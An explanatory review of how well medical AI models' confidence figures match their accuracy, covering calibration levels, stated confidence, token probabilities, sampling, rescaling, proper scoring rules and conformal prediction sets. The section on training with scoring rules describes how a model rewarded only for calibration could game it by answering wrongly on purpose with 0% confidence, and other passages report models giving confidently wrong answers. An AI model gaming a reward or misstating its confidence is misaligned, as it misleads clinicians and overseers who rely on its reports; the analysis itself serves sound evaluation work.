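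The opposite failure, good ranking with poor calibration, can be just as harmful. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a comparison of two British calculators of ten-year cardiovascular risk in 2 million patients. Their AUROCs were almost identical, at 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for a version of the Framingham score, but the Framingham score overestimated risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, almost twice the 110 selected by QRISK2.

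### Four levels of calibration

"Well calibrated" can be a modest claim or an impossible one. Van Calster and colleagues distinguish four levels, each stricter than the one before.

| Level | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Mean | The average figure equals the overall rate of events |
| Weak | The figures are also neither too extreme nor too cautious on average |
| Moderate | Among cases given any particular figure, that share have the event |
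| Strong | The figure is right for every combination of patient characteristics |

Researchers check the second level with the *calibration slope*, which should be 1. To calculate it, they fit a line that predicts the actual log-odds of the event from the model's log-odds. If the slope is 0.5 and the line passes through zero, the model's figures are too extreme at both ends. A printed 90% (odds of 9 to 1) then corresponds to an actual rate of 75% (3 to 1), and a printed 10% corresponds to 25%.

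A model can have the right spread and still fail the first level. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) tested an ovarian cancer model called ADNEX on 894 women. Its AUROC of 0.91 and slope of 0.93 were both good, but there were 23% more cancers than it predicted. A plot of predicted risks against observed rates showed that the model underestimated risk across almost the whole range. They recommend publishing such a plot because a single summary number may not show where the errors lie.

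The formal definition given earlier is the third level, and it still allows large errors in a subgroup. Suppose a model labels 100 answers 80%, and 80 are correct:

| Questions | Answers labelled 80% | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance unchanged for years | 80 | 72 (90%) |
| Guidance changed recently | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| All | 100 | 80 (80%) |

These numbers are invented, but models tend to be less accurate on newer guidelines, as Guan and colleagues found with TempoMed-Bench. The label is calibrated at the third level, and its ECE is 0. But a doctor who asks about a recent change sees 80% on answers that are wrong more often than right. The errors in the two rows cancel out, so no amount of data on the whole set would reveal the problem. A validity label could help, because the doctor would know from a warning that the guidance has changed which row the question belongs to.

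Only the fourth level would rule out such errors, and Van Calster and colleagues call it "utopic". Twenty yes-or-no characteristics produce more than a million combinations, most of which no hospital will see. There is also no final list of characteristics to include. Höltgen discusses the 87% risk of breast cancer that doctors gave the actor Angelina Jolie, which presumably came from data on women with a particular gene mutation. Adding her age or family history would have placed her in a different group, perhaps with a different rate, and both figures could be calibrated for their own groups.

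A developer can still check the third level separately in the groups that matter most. The 2024 evaluation of ADNEX did this for women before and after menopause, and *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* did it by race, gender, hospital and type of insurance. For answer confidence, a developer could sensibly also group answers by the age of the guidance and by medical specialty.

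Such checks need a lot of data. A common suggestion for a precise calibration curve is at least 200 cases with the event and 200 without. If a model is right 90% of the time, finding 200 wrong answers takes about 2,000 marked answers for each group. If only a few dozen recommendations in a specialty changed last year, a developer would have to write many different cases about each change, and the results would still depend on those few dozen recommendations.

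## How medical models produce confidence figures and how accurate these are

Developers have three main ways to estimate an existing model's confidence in its answer, which is different from the patient's risk. They can ask the model how confident it is, read the probability it assigned to its answer, or repeat the question and measure how closely the answers agree.

### Asking, reading and repeating

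Suppose the doctor with the breathless patient asks a model which test to do first, and it recommends D-dimer. The simplest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the model for one. The developer adds an instruction to rate confidence from 0 to 100, or sends the answer back in a second prompt and asks for a rating. This works with any chatbot and needs only a few extra words or one extra call. But the model generates the number in the same way as the rest of its text, and nothing in this method checks it against how often such answers have been right. In a longer answer, a single number also covers several claims, so 90% beside a paragraph on D-dimer doesn't show whether the doubt concerns the choice of test or the level that counts as raised.

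Another method uses the probabilities the model assigns to the next *token*, which is a word or piece of a word. If the model answers a multiple-choice question with "B", the probability of that letter can serve as the confidence figure. The model has already calculated this probability, so using it takes almost no extra computation, but the developer needs access to it. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* left out the Claude and Gemini models because their interfaces didn't supply these probabilities in 2024. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, had the same problem with GPT-5.

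Free-text answers are harder because they contain many tokens, each with its own probability. Suppose a model writes a diagnosis of five tokens and gives the first a probability of 0.20 and the others 0.95 each (invented figures). There are two obvious ways to combine them:

average = (0.20 + 4 × 0.95) / 5 = 0.80

product = 0.20 × 0.95⁴ = 0.16

The average token probability is high because the later tokens only complete a word the model has already begun. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a wrong diagnosis of "anticholinergic toxicity", a kind of drug poisoning, for which the average was 75.4%. Multiplying the token probabilities avoids this problem, but the product shrinks as an answer gets longer and covers only one wording. A model that divided its probability between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" would look unsure, even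 though the two terms mean the same thing.

Sampling gets around this by grouping answers by meaning. The developer puts the question to the model ten times, say, and lets chance vary the replies. If seven replies recommend D-dimer in whatever words, two recommend an immediate scan and one recommends a chest X-ray, the agreement is 70%. Many researchers use *semantic entropy* instead, which takes every group into account:

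entropy = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.80

Here pₖ is the share of replies in group k. The entropy is 0 when all ten replies agree and 2.30 when all ten differ, so a developer would have to convert it into a percentage.

Basic sampling needs no access to a model's internals, but ten answers take about ten times as much computation as one, and another program has to group the answers that mean the same thing. A model can also repeat a mistake, as GPT-4 did with its estimates for pneumonia. Ren and colleagues give the example of a patient who reports only a fever. A model may keep answering "flu" because flu is common in its training data, although a cold or pneumonia would explain the fever as well.

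### Stated confidence and token probability in 2024

*Token Probabilities* compares the two methods that need less computation on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. In May and June 2024, the researchers asked nine models for the letter of the right answer and a confidence rating from 0 to 100, and recorded the probability each model assigned to the letter it chose. The ratings were mostly multiples of five above 80, whether the answer was right or wrong. GPT-3.5 typically rated its confidence at 100, although it got about 60% of the questions right.

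The researchers judged both figures by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For each possible cut-off, the curve plots the share of correct answers that score above it against the share of wrong answers that do. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

| Model | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of token probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
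| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different ranges, 0.52 to 0.68 for stated confidence and 0.71 to 0.87 for token probability, but the gap is wide in both sets of figures.

Based on its detailed results, GPT-4o would make about 110 errors in 1,000 answers. Using the best cut-off for token probability, a doctor would check about 280 answers and find 96 of the errors. Using stated confidence, the doctor would check about 380 and find 81. Checking 280 answers at random would find about 31. These results somewhat overstate how well both methods work, because the researchers chose each cut-off using the same questions they tested it on.

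Token probabilities ranked the answers well, but they would make misleading labels. GPT-4o's best cut-off rounds to 100%, so an answer with a probability of 98% would fall in the doubtful group, in which only 66% of answers were right. The figures from Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, had a Brier score of 0.35, which is worse than the 0.25 that printing 50% beside every answer would have scored. Yet Gemma's AUROC was 0.74, so its figures contained useful information that a developer could extract by rescaling them.

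### Whether newer models do better

The models in that test are old. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) tested six models, most of them newer, on 2,000 questions each from MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical exam questions. They asked for the confidence rating in a second prompt and reported ECE, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

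| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

The 2024 results made stated confidence look nearly useless, but in Boie and colleagues' study, the best models' stated confidence was within about 6 percentage points of their actual accuracy. The results are compatible because the two studies measured different properties. Boie and colleagues report no AUROC, and a model can have a low ECE even if it gives every answer the same confidence figure. In the 2024 test, GPT-4o had a calibration error below 10 points but an AUROC of only 0.70.

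Greater accuracy might also explain much of the improvement in calibration from GPT-4o to GPT-5. If an overconfident model keeps giving the same confidence figures but gets more answers right, its calibration improves. GPT-5's accuracy was 5.4 points higher than GPT-4o's, and its ECE was 6.4 points lower.

Tahermazandarani and colleagues provide better evidence of progress. On 500 MedMCQA questions, GPT-4o's stated confidence averaged 90.9%, but only 78.4% of its answers were right. GPT-5's stated confidence averaged 80.9%, and 82.8% of its answers were right. Wrong answers with high stated confidence made up 18.0% of all GPT-4o's answers and 3.4% of GPT-5's. That is about 83% of GPT-4o's errors and about 20% of GPT-5's. GPT-5's confidence figures therefore probably separate right answers from wrong ones better, though the researchers don't report an AUROC either.

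The wording of the prompt also matters. An earlier study by Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, asked 12 models to divide 100% among the four options of each question. GPT-4o's average confidence was only 63%, although it got 74% of the questions right. The same model looked about 11 points underconfident in this study and 12 points overconfident in another. The studies also used different questions, but a developer can't assume that a published calibration result holds for a different prompt.

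Omar and colleagues also found that the 12 models were almost as confident in their wrong answers (74.4% on average) as in their right ones (76.1%). Weaker models tended to be more confident than stronger ones, so a doctor comparing two chatbots by their stated confidence might well choose the worse one.

#### Differences between specialties

Calibration also varied by subject in Boie and colleagues' test. Averaged over the six models, ECE ranged from 0.041 for questions on skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where models were systematically overconfident. The researchers suggest that preventive medicine may have more ambiguous answers. An outdated answer key would also make models look overconfident, because current advice would be marked wrong, but the researchers didn't test either explanation.

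Each specialty had only 100 questions, which inflates the smaller figures. A perfectly calibrated model that gave 90% confidence to all 100 answers would still have an average ECE of about 0.024 by chance, and spreading the answers over several confidence levels would raise it further. The 0.041 for skin could therefore be partly noise, but the 0.141 is too large to be mostly noise.

### Results for sampling

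Sampling has mostly done well on exam questions. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2025) tested ten open models on 1,810 questions from 11 specialties. They generated ten answers to each question, shuffling the options each time, and calculated semantic entropy. Semantic entropy performed best overall, with higher AUROCs and lower calibration errors than most single-answer methods. They report that Savage and colleagues, in *Large language model uncertainty proxies* (2025), had reached a similar conclusion with older models on questions about diagnosis and treatment. In that study, agreement between samples beat the alternatives on both discrimination and calibration, although its calibration was still less than ideal.

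Model size mattered less than one might expect in both respects. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model that Testoni and Calixto tested, had the highest AUROC with semantic entropy, so disagreement among its answers was a good guide to which ones to doubt. But it was also among the worst calibrated, meaning that its confidence figures were a poor guide to how often it was right. In paediatrics, DeepSeek-R1-70B got about 89% of the questions right and Llama 3.1 70B about 85%, yet the Llama model was better calibrated. A hospital that chose a model by accuracy alone could therefore get less well-calibrated confidence figures.

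Testoni and Calixto's models ended each long answer with the letter of an option, and the researchers grouped the answers by letter. This avoids the hardest part of sampling, deciding whether two pieces of free text mean the same thing. Ren and colleagues had to compare the meanings of open-ended diagnoses, and their choice of software strongly affected the results. They measured how closely the average agreement between GPT-4.1's answers followed its accuracy as it received more information about patients. On one set of dialogues, the correlation was 0.83 when a general language model called BERT compared the answers, and 0.11 when a medical version of BERT did so.

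### Questions with no right answer

Doctors most need a low confidence figure when a model has no good answer. Tahermazandarani and colleagues simulated this by replacing the correct option in their 500 questions with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer".

| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Average stated confidence | Wrong answer with confidence above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
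| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 86.3% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 87.1% | 42.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.8% | over 99% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 69.1% | 18.6% |

GPT-5 abstained least often of these four models but made the fewest confident errors. When the right answer was unavailable, its average confidence fell by about 12 points, which was far too little given that about 81% of its answers were then wrong.

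Token probability was not a reliable alternative to stated confidence. GPT-4o's token probability averaged 88.3%, slightly higher than its stated confidence. Llama 3 8B had a token probability of 28.0%, close to a random guess among four options, but a stated confidence of 97.0%.

The low abstention rates may exaggerate the problem. Removing the correct option doesn't remove any information about the patient, so "insufficient information" was false for any model that could work out the missing answer. Such a model should still have given a low confidence figure to whichever wrong option it picked.

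The researchers also added warnings to the original questions, such as a note that some clinical details might be incomplete, without removing any details. Confidence and accuracy both barely changed. The researchers regard the stable confidence as a failure to respond to uncertainty, but a calibrated model's confidence should stay the same if a warning doesn't affect how often the model is right.

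*CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of 17 models, using two sets of exam questions and a set of difficult real cases from the medical journal JAMA. When "None of the Above" replaced the correct answer to a JAMA case, GPT-5.2 chose that option about half the time and GPT-4o about 30% of the time. GPT-5.2's rate fell to 25% when the option read "I don't know" and to 20% when it read "I need assistance".

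Guo and colleagues interpret the drop as an aversion to admitting uncertainty. Some of it could have another explanation, because "None of the Above" was the correct answer, whereas a model that had recognised the disease would have no reason to choose "I don't know". But that doesn't explain why GPT-5.2 picked a wrong diagnosis in about three-quarters of the cases where "I don't know" was available. The gap between finding a right answer and rejecting wrong ones also tended to grow with model size, so larger models can't be relied on to close it.

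### Patients who reveal their symptoms gradually

Patients rarely present all the relevant facts at once, as an exam question does. In January 2026, Ren and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.1 on 583 cases revealed in stages. The cases included synthetic patients, recorded doctor-patient consultations, and exam questions with the options removed. The models made a diagnosis after the first sentence or exchange, and again after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the information. The researchers then compared 27 versions of the three methods, 16 of which need access to a model's internals.

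The best method depended on the type of case. Sampling was best at separating right from wrong diagnoses on the exam cases, where stated confidence did poorly, but stated confidence was best on both kinds of dialogue. One token-based method had an AUROC of 0.77 for Llama 3.1 on the exam cases and 0.50 on the synthetic patients. A developer who chose a method from exam results could therefore choose the wrong one for a chatbot that interviews patients.

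Stated confidence may have done well on the dialogues partly because the amount of information varied so much. A model can easily give a low figure to a diagnosis based on a single exchange. GPT-4.1's average stated confidence rose almost exactly in step with its accuracy as information accumulated, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99. But each correlation rests on only six levels of information, and it shows that the averages rise together, not that the figures can distinguish between two patients who have given equally full histories.

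A diagnosis can also be right by luck. Stomach pain and a fever fit food poisoning, but they also fit appendicitis and a urinary tract infection, so a model that says "food poisoning" too early deserves a low figure even if it turns out to be correct. Ren and colleagues designed a method called MedConf to take this into account. It works in four steps:

1. The model proposes a diagnosis from what the patient has said so far.
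2. The system retrieves medical texts about that disease, and the model lists the expected symptoms and how important each one is.
3. The model marks each symptom as supported, missing or contradicted by the patient's account.
4. The model uses the marked list to give a figure from 0 to 100.

For a patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, MedConf gives a diagnosis of appendicitis a confidence figure of 30 because decisive symptoms are missing. On the synthetic patients, its AUROC with Llama 3.1 was 0.129 higher than the average for the 27 other methods. Some of those methods did no better than chance, which lowers the average, but Ren and colleagues report that MedConf also beat the best existing methods. MedConf also helps doctors decide what to ask next by showing them which symptoms are missing.

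### X-rays and a penalty for confident errors

Most of these tests measure confidence separately from accuracy, but RadLE 2.0, a 2026 test from Ashoka University in India, combines them in one score. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, 16 models diagnosed 200 radiology cases, rated their confidence from 0 to 4 and could reply "I don't know". A correct answer with high confidence earned full points, a wrong answer with high confidence lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. The team has announced a full paper.

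Gemini 3 Pro made the most correct diagnoses of any model and came close to the radiologists, but it didn't have the highest combined score. Open models and those trained for medicine attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with medium or high confidence. According to the team, several models would have scored much better if they had answered "I don't know" more often.

The scoring rule punishes confident guessing but gives little reason for finer calibration. Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right, and the model can stake s points on it. The expected score is:

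p × s − (1 − p) × s = s × (2p − 1)

This is positive whenever p is above 50%. If all the confidence levels work this way, the best strategy is to claim full confidence at 51% and say "I don't know" at 49%. A model could therefore rank first without distinguishing a 60% answer from a 95% one. The Brier score doesn't have this flaw, because a model gets the best expected result by stating its actual probability.

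Accuracy on such cases has risen quickly. On the first version of the test, the best model was right about 30% of the time in September 2025. By November, Gemini 3.0 Pro had reached 51%, compared with 45% for radiology trainees and 83% for qualified radiologists (Datta, Buchireddygari et al., 2025, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*).

### From exam questions to patients

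Exam questions are convenient for measuring calibration because each has one agreed answer, but they are a weak guide to how accurate confidence figures would be in a clinic. The options list the diagnoses to consider, and the question writer has already picked out the relevant facts. When Guo and colleagues added more plausible wrong options, accuracy fell, and using a larger model reduced this drop less on the JAMA cases than on the US exam questions. Even the JAMA cases are tidier than ordinary practice, since an editor chose them and someone wrote the options.

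Errors in the answer key can also make a model look overconfident, because correct answers given with high confidence are marked wrong. All ten models that Testoni and Calixto tested scored between 27% and 35% on speech and language pathology, barely above chance, although several got more than 85% right in occupational therapy. The questions may simply be very hard, but such uniformly low scores could also come from errors in the key.

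Confidence figures have performed worse on real patient records than on exams. In Gao and colleagues' hospital study, next-word probabilities ranked patients no better than chance. The models were old and had to predict the patient's condition rather than judge an answer, but the result still gives reason to doubt that an AUROC of 0.87 on exam questions would hold in a hospital.

There seems to be no published calibration study of medical answers from the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The closest work is *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026), a test by Cortico Health Technologies, which makes clinical software. It gave 20 models the histories of 900 synthetic patients and scored whether they flagged those who needed urgent tests or referral.

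| Model | Serious cases missed | Benign cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9% | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.2% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.0% | 40.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.4% | 6.9% |

The newest models missed about as few serious cases as GPT-5.2 but raised fewer false alarms. Two of the ranked models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, wrote the reference ratings that the company used to check its scoring rules. Claude Opus 5.5 helped draft the rules, so the scores may favour these models. Each model also gave probabilities for up to five diagnoses, but these don't count towards the safety score. The company has the true conditions on file, so it could check how well calibrated the probabilities are without running the models again.

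Good calibration on these synthetic patients would not carry over directly to a GP's surgery, because serious conditions are 4 to 16 times as common in the test data as in primary care. Suppose a model gives a patient a 40% risk of having a serious condition, and that figure is calibrated for the test data. The odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. If the condition is one-eighth as common in the surgery and causes the same symptoms, the odds for a GP's patient with those symptoms fall to roughly 0.083, a risk of about 8%.

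## Correcting confidence figures and keeping them correct

GPT-4o's token probabilities ranked exam answers well, but so many were close to 100% that an answer at 98% was one of the doubtful ones. A developer can often correct such probabilities without changing the model. The developer marks a large batch of answers as right or wrong, finds a rule that converts the model's probabilities to the observed success rates, and applies that rule to later answers.

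### Rescaling on held-out cases

The marked answers must come from cases that the model didn't train on. The developer also needs a second batch of cases for testing, because a correction rule nearly always looks good on the cases used to create it.

*Temperature scaling* has one adjustable number, T. Ashby, Nguyen and Luo (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, give the usual formula, in which software divides the model's raw score z for each option by T before converting the scores into probabilities:

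pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

A T above 1 lowers the model's confidence. For a yes-or-no figure, the correction divides the log-odds by T. With T = 2, a figure of 98% (odds of 49 to 1) becomes 87.5% (7 to 1), 99.9% becomes about 97%, and 50% is unchanged.

*Platt scaling* has a second number, which can move all the figures up or down together:

log-odds of new figure = a + b × log-odds of old figure

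The developer finds a and b by logistic regression on the marked cases. The ovarian cancer model ADNEX predicted too few cancers across almost the whole range, so it mainly needs a higher a. Its calibration slope was already close to 1, so temperature scaling would help little.

*Isotonic regression* assumes only that the success rate never falls as the model's figure rises. Where the data break that order, it merges neighbouring groups. In this invented example, each group has 50 answers:

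| Model's figure | Correct | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30 (60%) | 60% |
| 80% | 36 (72%) | 70% |
| 90% | 34 (68%) | 70% |
| 95% | 43 (86%) | 86% |

This method can fit any rising curve, but it needs more data than the other two and can erase distinctions, as it does here between 80% and 90%. Platt scaling with a positive b keeps every case in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance* calls this a critical feature for models that predict sepsis.

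None of these methods adds information. GPT-3.5 typically gave its exam answers a confidence of 100 and got about 60% right, so an accurate correction would label nearly all of them roughly 60%. Sharma, Patel and colleagues likewise point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2026) that rescaling alone cannot correct errors caused by missing evidence.

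A correction fitted to one kind of document may also fail on another. *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (2026) reports that models were underconfident when extracting facts from US drug labels but overconfident on radiology reports. A correction fitted to the drug labels would have raised confidence figures that were already too high for the radiology reports.

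### Training a model to give accurate figures

A developer who can retrain the model can try to get better confidence figures from the start. Reasoning models usually learn by trial and error, with one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one. A lucky guess scores the same as a well-founded answer, and the stated confidence has no effect on the score.

A *proper scoring rule* changes this. A rule is proper if a model gets its best expected score by stating the actual probability that its answer is right. The Brier score is one example. If the answer has probability p of being right and the model states q, the expected penalty is:

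p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on q, so the expected penalty is smallest when q equals p. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the expected penalty is 0.21 for a stated figure of 70%, 0.25 for 50% and 0.30 for 100%. If the penalty were the unsquared distance between the figure and the outcome, exaggerating would reduce it. The expected penalty would then be 0.42 for a stated figure of 70% and only 0.30 for 100%.

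The logarithmic rule is also proper. It gives log q for a correct answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one, so it penalizes confident errors heavily. A wrong answer given with 99% confidence loses 4.6 points, compared with 0.98 under the Brier score.

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, used the logarithmic rule to train Llama 3 8B on general trivia. The model wrote an answer, which the researchers held fixed, and the reward depended only on the confidence it then stated, from 0 to 10. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions not used in training, the calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.448 to 0.115 and the AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.66, while accuracy stayed at about 51%. The confidence figures went from useless to moderately informative, although the AUROC was well below the 0.86 the model reached on trivia. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical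 Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applied the same reward to a model that makes clinical decisions.

#### Why the choice of rule matters

Holding the answer fixed prevents a kind of cheating. If the reward covered only calibration and the model could choose its answer, it could write something certain to be wrong, state 0% and get a perfect score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoided this by adding a point for correctness to the Brier penalty:

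reward = C − (q − C)², where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one

If the model states q = p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². This rises with p, so the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its actual probability.

The logarithmic rule doesn't work in the same formula. A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence scores 0, but an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The model would therefore score better by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that combining correctness with a proper rule works for any such rule whose penalties are bounded, provided that correctness is weighted heavily enough.

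They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that required combining several paragraphs, some of which had been removed. Ordinary training gave 63.0% accuracy and an ECE of 0.37, while the combined reward gave 62.1% and 0.03. On six other sets of questions, none specifically medical, the ECE was 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.21 with the combined reward. An average gap of 21 points between confidence and accuracy is still far too large for a clinical label. The theorem identifies the best policy, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find that policy or that the policy will carry over to new subjects.

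Instructions improved calibration much less than the reward did. Telling the ordinarily trained model to analyse its own uncertainty before giving a figure lowered its ECE on the original task only from 0.37 to 0.34.

#### Medical images

Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, trained two models that answer questions about medical images. They had the models answer each training question ten times and used the share of correct answers as the target for confidence. They also replaced some images with a black rectangle, so that a model would learn to lower its confidence when it lost the evidence. These are the results for MedGemma-4B, which trained on the first of the three question sets:

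| Question set | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA | 0.146 | 0.184 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| PMC-VQA | 0.445 | 0.097 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| MedXpertQA | 0.656 | 0.184 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

The average ECE fell by 63%, yet it rose on the set that the model trained on. Part of the reason may be an extra term in the training penalty that pulls every figure towards 50%, which the researchers added because the figures otherwise collapsed to the extremes. If the Brier term has weight λ and the pull has weight 1 − λ, and other terms are left aside, the best figure to state is:

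q = λp + (1 − λ) × 0.5

With λ = 0.7, the value in one version of the model, the confidence figure that minimizes the penalty for an answer with a 90% chance of being correct is 78%. The penalty as a whole is therefore no longer a proper scoring rule. A developer could rescale the figures afterwards to correct this, because the shift leaves the order of the answers unchanged.

Rescaling could not do the same for MedXpertQA, the hardest set, on which the model got 23% of answers right. ECE improved greatly, but AUROC was close to chance, as it was for every method the researchers tried. The rescaled confidence figures reflected the model's low overall accuracy on these questions but barely distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones.

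### Probabilities over a fixed list

A third approach replaces the written confidence figure with a probability for each possible answer. The developer lists the answers, and the model returns probabilities that total 100%. In *OmniMed-Jev*, Tang and Chen (2026) built such a model for medical images. It reads the question and the options, scores each option and converts the scores into probabilities. They trained it with cross-entropy, the logarithmic rule extended to several options, so accurate probabilities again earn the best expected score.

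Tang and Chen compared it with a version of the same small medical model that writes its answers as text.

| Task | ECE, written answers | ECE, OmniMed-Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an organ or tissue class | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Detecting findings on chest X-rays | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Counting blood cells | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| Estimating heart function or a retinal score | 0.13 | 0.09 |

The two were about equally accurate, except that the text version counted cells better. But Tang and Chen acknowledge that they cannot attribute the gain in calibration to the output format alone, because OmniMed-Jev also learned from more labels per image and had an extra trained component. The test images came from the same sources as the training images, so the results don't show how well OmniMed-Jev would do at a new hospital.

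The text version's figures are also questionable. It doesn't produce a probability for each option, so Tang and Chen reconstructed one from its token probabilities. For cell counts, the reconstruction never picked the correct number in 126 cases, so the 0.42 mostly reflects a failed reconstruction. Something similar may have happened with the chest X-rays. As the researchers went from the most to the least confident decisions, the average error rate was 25% for the text version and 1.3% for OmniMed-Jev. The two models' actual answers were too similar in accuracy to explain that gap. The reconstructed choices probably weren't always the ones the text version would have written.

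OmniMed-Jev's chest X-ray figures were almost perfectly calibrated, but they were much worse than the text version's at separating good answers from bad. Resolution, the part of the Brier score that measures this, was 0.010 for chest X-rays and 0.078 for text. Tang and Chen argue that the difference does not matter in practice because the text version's figures were so inflated. But their main comparison uses uncorrected figures, and rescaling might have removed much of that inflation.

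A fixed list also causes a problem when the right answer isn't on it. The probabilities still add up to 100%, so all of it goes to wrong options. When Tang and Chen removed the correct option, the model usually chose a plausible runner-up. A clinical list therefore needs a "none of these" entry, and the training data needs cases where that entry is correct.

### Sets of diagnoses with a guarantee

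*Conformal prediction* returns a set of possible answers instead of a single answer with a confidence figure. The developer chooses an error rate α, such as 10%, and the method produces sets that contain the true answer at least 90% of the time on average. This holds even if the underlying model's probabilities are not calibrated.

Suppose a hospital has 99 past patients with known diagnoses (the numbers here are invented):

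1. For each patient, the software calculates how badly the model did, as 1 minus the probability it gave to the true diagnosis.
2. It sorts the 99 scores and takes the one at position (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 90. Say this score is 0.85.
3. For a new patient, it keeps every diagnosis with a score of 0.85 or less, which means a probability of at least 15%.

If the model gives a breathless patient a 45% probability of pneumonia, 30% of pulmonary embolism, 17% of heart failure and 8% of pericarditis, the set contains the first three diagnoses.

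The guarantee comes from ranking the patients' scores. If the new patient comes from the same mix as the other 99, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the true diagnosis. Statisticians call the assumption about the patient mix *exchangeability*, meaning that the order in which the patients arrived carries no information.

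#### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% is an average over patients. Among 1,000 patients, the sets might contain the true diagnosis for 846 of 900 with common diseases (94%) and 54 of 100 with rare ones (54%). The total is 900, so the guarantee holds, but the set for a patient with a rare disease is only slightly more likely than not to contain the true diagnosis. This breathless patient's chance of having one of the three listed diseases may also differ from 90%. For example, her doctor may know that she recently had a long operation, which the average doesn't take into account.

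Ashby and colleagues note that an exact guarantee for every kind of patient is impossible with a finite number of cases. A developer can calibrate separately for each diagnosis so that each has its own guarantee, but each guarantee is then based on fewer cases.

The average is also taken over possible calibration samples, so a hospital's own long-run rate depends on which past patients are in its sample. With 99 past patients, that rate varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. With 1,000, the standard deviation is about 1 point. Small shortfalls in a test are therefore unsurprising. For example, *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* reports rates of 94.2%, 89.7% and 79.7% against targets of 95%, 90% and 80%.

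If the new patients differ from the old ones, the argument about ranks fails. *SConU* (Wang, Wang and colleagues) warns that the error rate then has no upper limit. Some variants give more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones, but the developer has to estimate how the patients have changed.

A prediction set can also be correct but useless, as a list of every known disease would be. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets with the classes that several experts had assigned to each image. The sets reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely ones. Even a short set can be misread. In *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, a study of lung cancer, an ambiguous set means that the measurements don't settle whether the patient will respond to treatment,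 not that treatment will fail.

#### Sets of whole reports

A "correct" answer is harder to define when the output is free text. In *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues (2026) had a model write ten candidate reports for each chest X-ray study, aiming for a set that contained at least one acceptable report. Calibrating such a set requires data on which past reports were acceptable. Earlier systems determined this with CheXbert, a program that compares the findings in a generated report with those in the original.

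Radiologists judged 970 of the generated reports and found 39% acceptable. CheXbert's scores were not positively related to the radiologists' judgments. One reason is that CheXbert treats the original report as correct, but the radiologists rejected 30 of the 97 originals. It also counts a missed collapsed lung and an invented minor bone change as one error each.

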